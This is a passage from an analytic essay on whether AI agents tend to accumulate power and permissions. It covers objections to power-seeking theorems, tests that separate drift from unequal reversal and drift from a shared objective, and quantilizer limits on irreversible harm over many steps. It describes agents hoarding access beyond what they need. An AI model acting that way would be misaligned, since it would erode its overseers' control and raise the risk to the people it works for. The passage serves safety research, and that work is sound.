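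Thorstad cites work by Dmitri Gallow which suggests that, if we assume little about designers, we can conclude only that agents will tend to preserve their options, keep their current goals and leave less to chance. Gallow argues that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

These objections are strongest against predictions of catastrophe. A shared component only 1% of the size of each step would overtake the random scatter within 10,000 steps, and Thorstad accepts that most people pursue money and other forms of power to some extent. But his objections also mean that we can't use the theorems to determine whether the component is that large, or even its direction. If designers reward an agent for giving up permissions it doesn't need, the shared component might reduce its access.

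The compounding argument also concerns mild agents, not the optimal ones in Turner and colleagues' proofs. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that advanced agents trained with most reward functions would tend to seek power. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they have proved.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

The simplest test is to make every step as easy to reverse as it was to take. The drift should then stop if unequal reversal caused it, but continue if the objectives have a common component.

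Agents that plan ahead complicate this test. They may have been asking for more access only because it would be hard to get later. That reason disappears once access is easy to regain, so the drift could stop even though it came from a shared preference. Researchers could avoid this problem by recording the requests made in an ordinary office and carrying out the same requests in an office with equal reversal. Any imbalance in the requests would still cause drift, but failed reversals would no longer contribute to it.

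The request log alone might show why the number of records is rising. Suppose it rises by an average of 0.01 per request. If the cause is that 2% of removals fail, then 10,000 balanced requests will include about 100 failed removals, which are easy to count. If the cause is a common component, 50.5% of the requests will be for additions. That is only 50 more than half of 10,000, no larger than the typical random variation. The excess would reach twice the typical variation only after about 40,000 requests. If both causes are at work, the log can show how much each contributes.

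Agents that all wanted to keep their options open would tend to conserve money and documents as well as collect permissions. If permissions accumulate while money and documents dwindle, unequal reversal is a more likely explanation than a shared aim.

### A limit on the risk over many steps

Whatever causes a drift, a company using AI agents will want to know how likely they are to do irreversible harm. For a quantilizer, the company can calculate an upper limit on that likelihood without knowing the quantilizer's objectives. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantilizer picks any action at most 1/*q* times as often as the baseline does. With *q* = 0.1, the actions it keeps become ten times as likely, so that their probabilities still add up to 1.

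Suppose that in any state the agent reaches, the baseline's chance of causing irreversible harm in one step is at most *c*. To calculate this chance, we multiply the probability of each action by the probability that it does harm, then add up the results. The quantilizer is at most 1/*q* times as likely as the baseline to take any given action, so its chance of causing harm is at most *c*/*q* per step. The chance of harm at least once in *n* steps can't exceed the sum of the chances for each step, so it is at most *nc*/*q*. If *c* is one in a million, *q* is 0.1 and *n* is 10,000, the limit is 10%.

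Carey's result covers a single selection, and the limit for *n* steps is derived from it. MIRI gives the same factor for average costs, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has at most ten times the baseline's expected cost. The *n*-step derivation assumes nothing about the objectives, which can be the same at every step or conflict, and it doesn't require the steps to be independent.

The quantilizer reaches the limit of *c*/*q* only in the worst case, when all the harmful actions are in its top tenth. If its rankings are unrelated to harm, a harmful action has a one-in-ten chance of being in the top tenth, where it becomes ten times as likely to be chosen, so the average risk is still *c*. Over 10,000 steps, that comes to about 1%, the same as for the baseline. Varied objectives can therefore reduce the risk if they are less likely than a single shared objective to favour harmful actions every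 time, but they do so by making harm less likely, not by undoing it afterwards.

The limit also depends on the baseline staying safe. Someone with access to five systems might have a one in a million chance of doing irreversible harm with an ordinary action. In the earlier example, an agent that kept every permission had access to about 120 systems after three years. If the chance of harm grew in proportion, *c* would rise to 24 in a million. The sum would then give a limit of 240%, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 100%. A slightly sharper formula, 1 − (1 − *c*/*q*)^*n*, gives 91%, compared with 9.5% for the original *c*. A ratchet in permissions can therefore make the guarantee almost useless, even if the agent follows the quantilizer's rule at every step.

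Selecting once instead of at every step can reduce this problem. For tasks with many steps, Carey treats a whole policy as a single action, so the quantilizer picks from the top tenth of complete policies. If human policies have at most a 1% chance of causing harm over 10,000 steps, the quantilizer's chance is again at most 10%. The baseline now has to be safe only in the situations that human policies lead to, not in every state that repeated selection might reach. However, selecting once improves performance less than selecting at every step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to Markov decision processes and gives an algorithm that is not fundamentally harder to run than ordinary optimization.

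Carey tested quantilizers on three simple video games in which the proxy reward differed from the true aim. In one, the aim was to get a car to a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being further to the right. Agents trained to maximize the proxy scored well on it but poorly on the true aim in all three games, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with agents that imitated people, the quantilizers did substantially better in only one game, with *q* = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. These quantilizers learned from samples of human play, so they only approximated the rule, and Carey warns that they may fall short of its guarantee. Even a small error could matter when the harmful actions have a probability of one in a million.

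Demski and Garrabrant's doubts about the baseline apply to *c* too, because such a small chance is hard to measure. To be 95% confident that an action's chance of harm is below one in a million, an observer would need to see about three million harmless actions. Those actions would also have to come from situations like the ones the agent will face, so data from people with access to five systems are weak evidence about an agent with access to 120.
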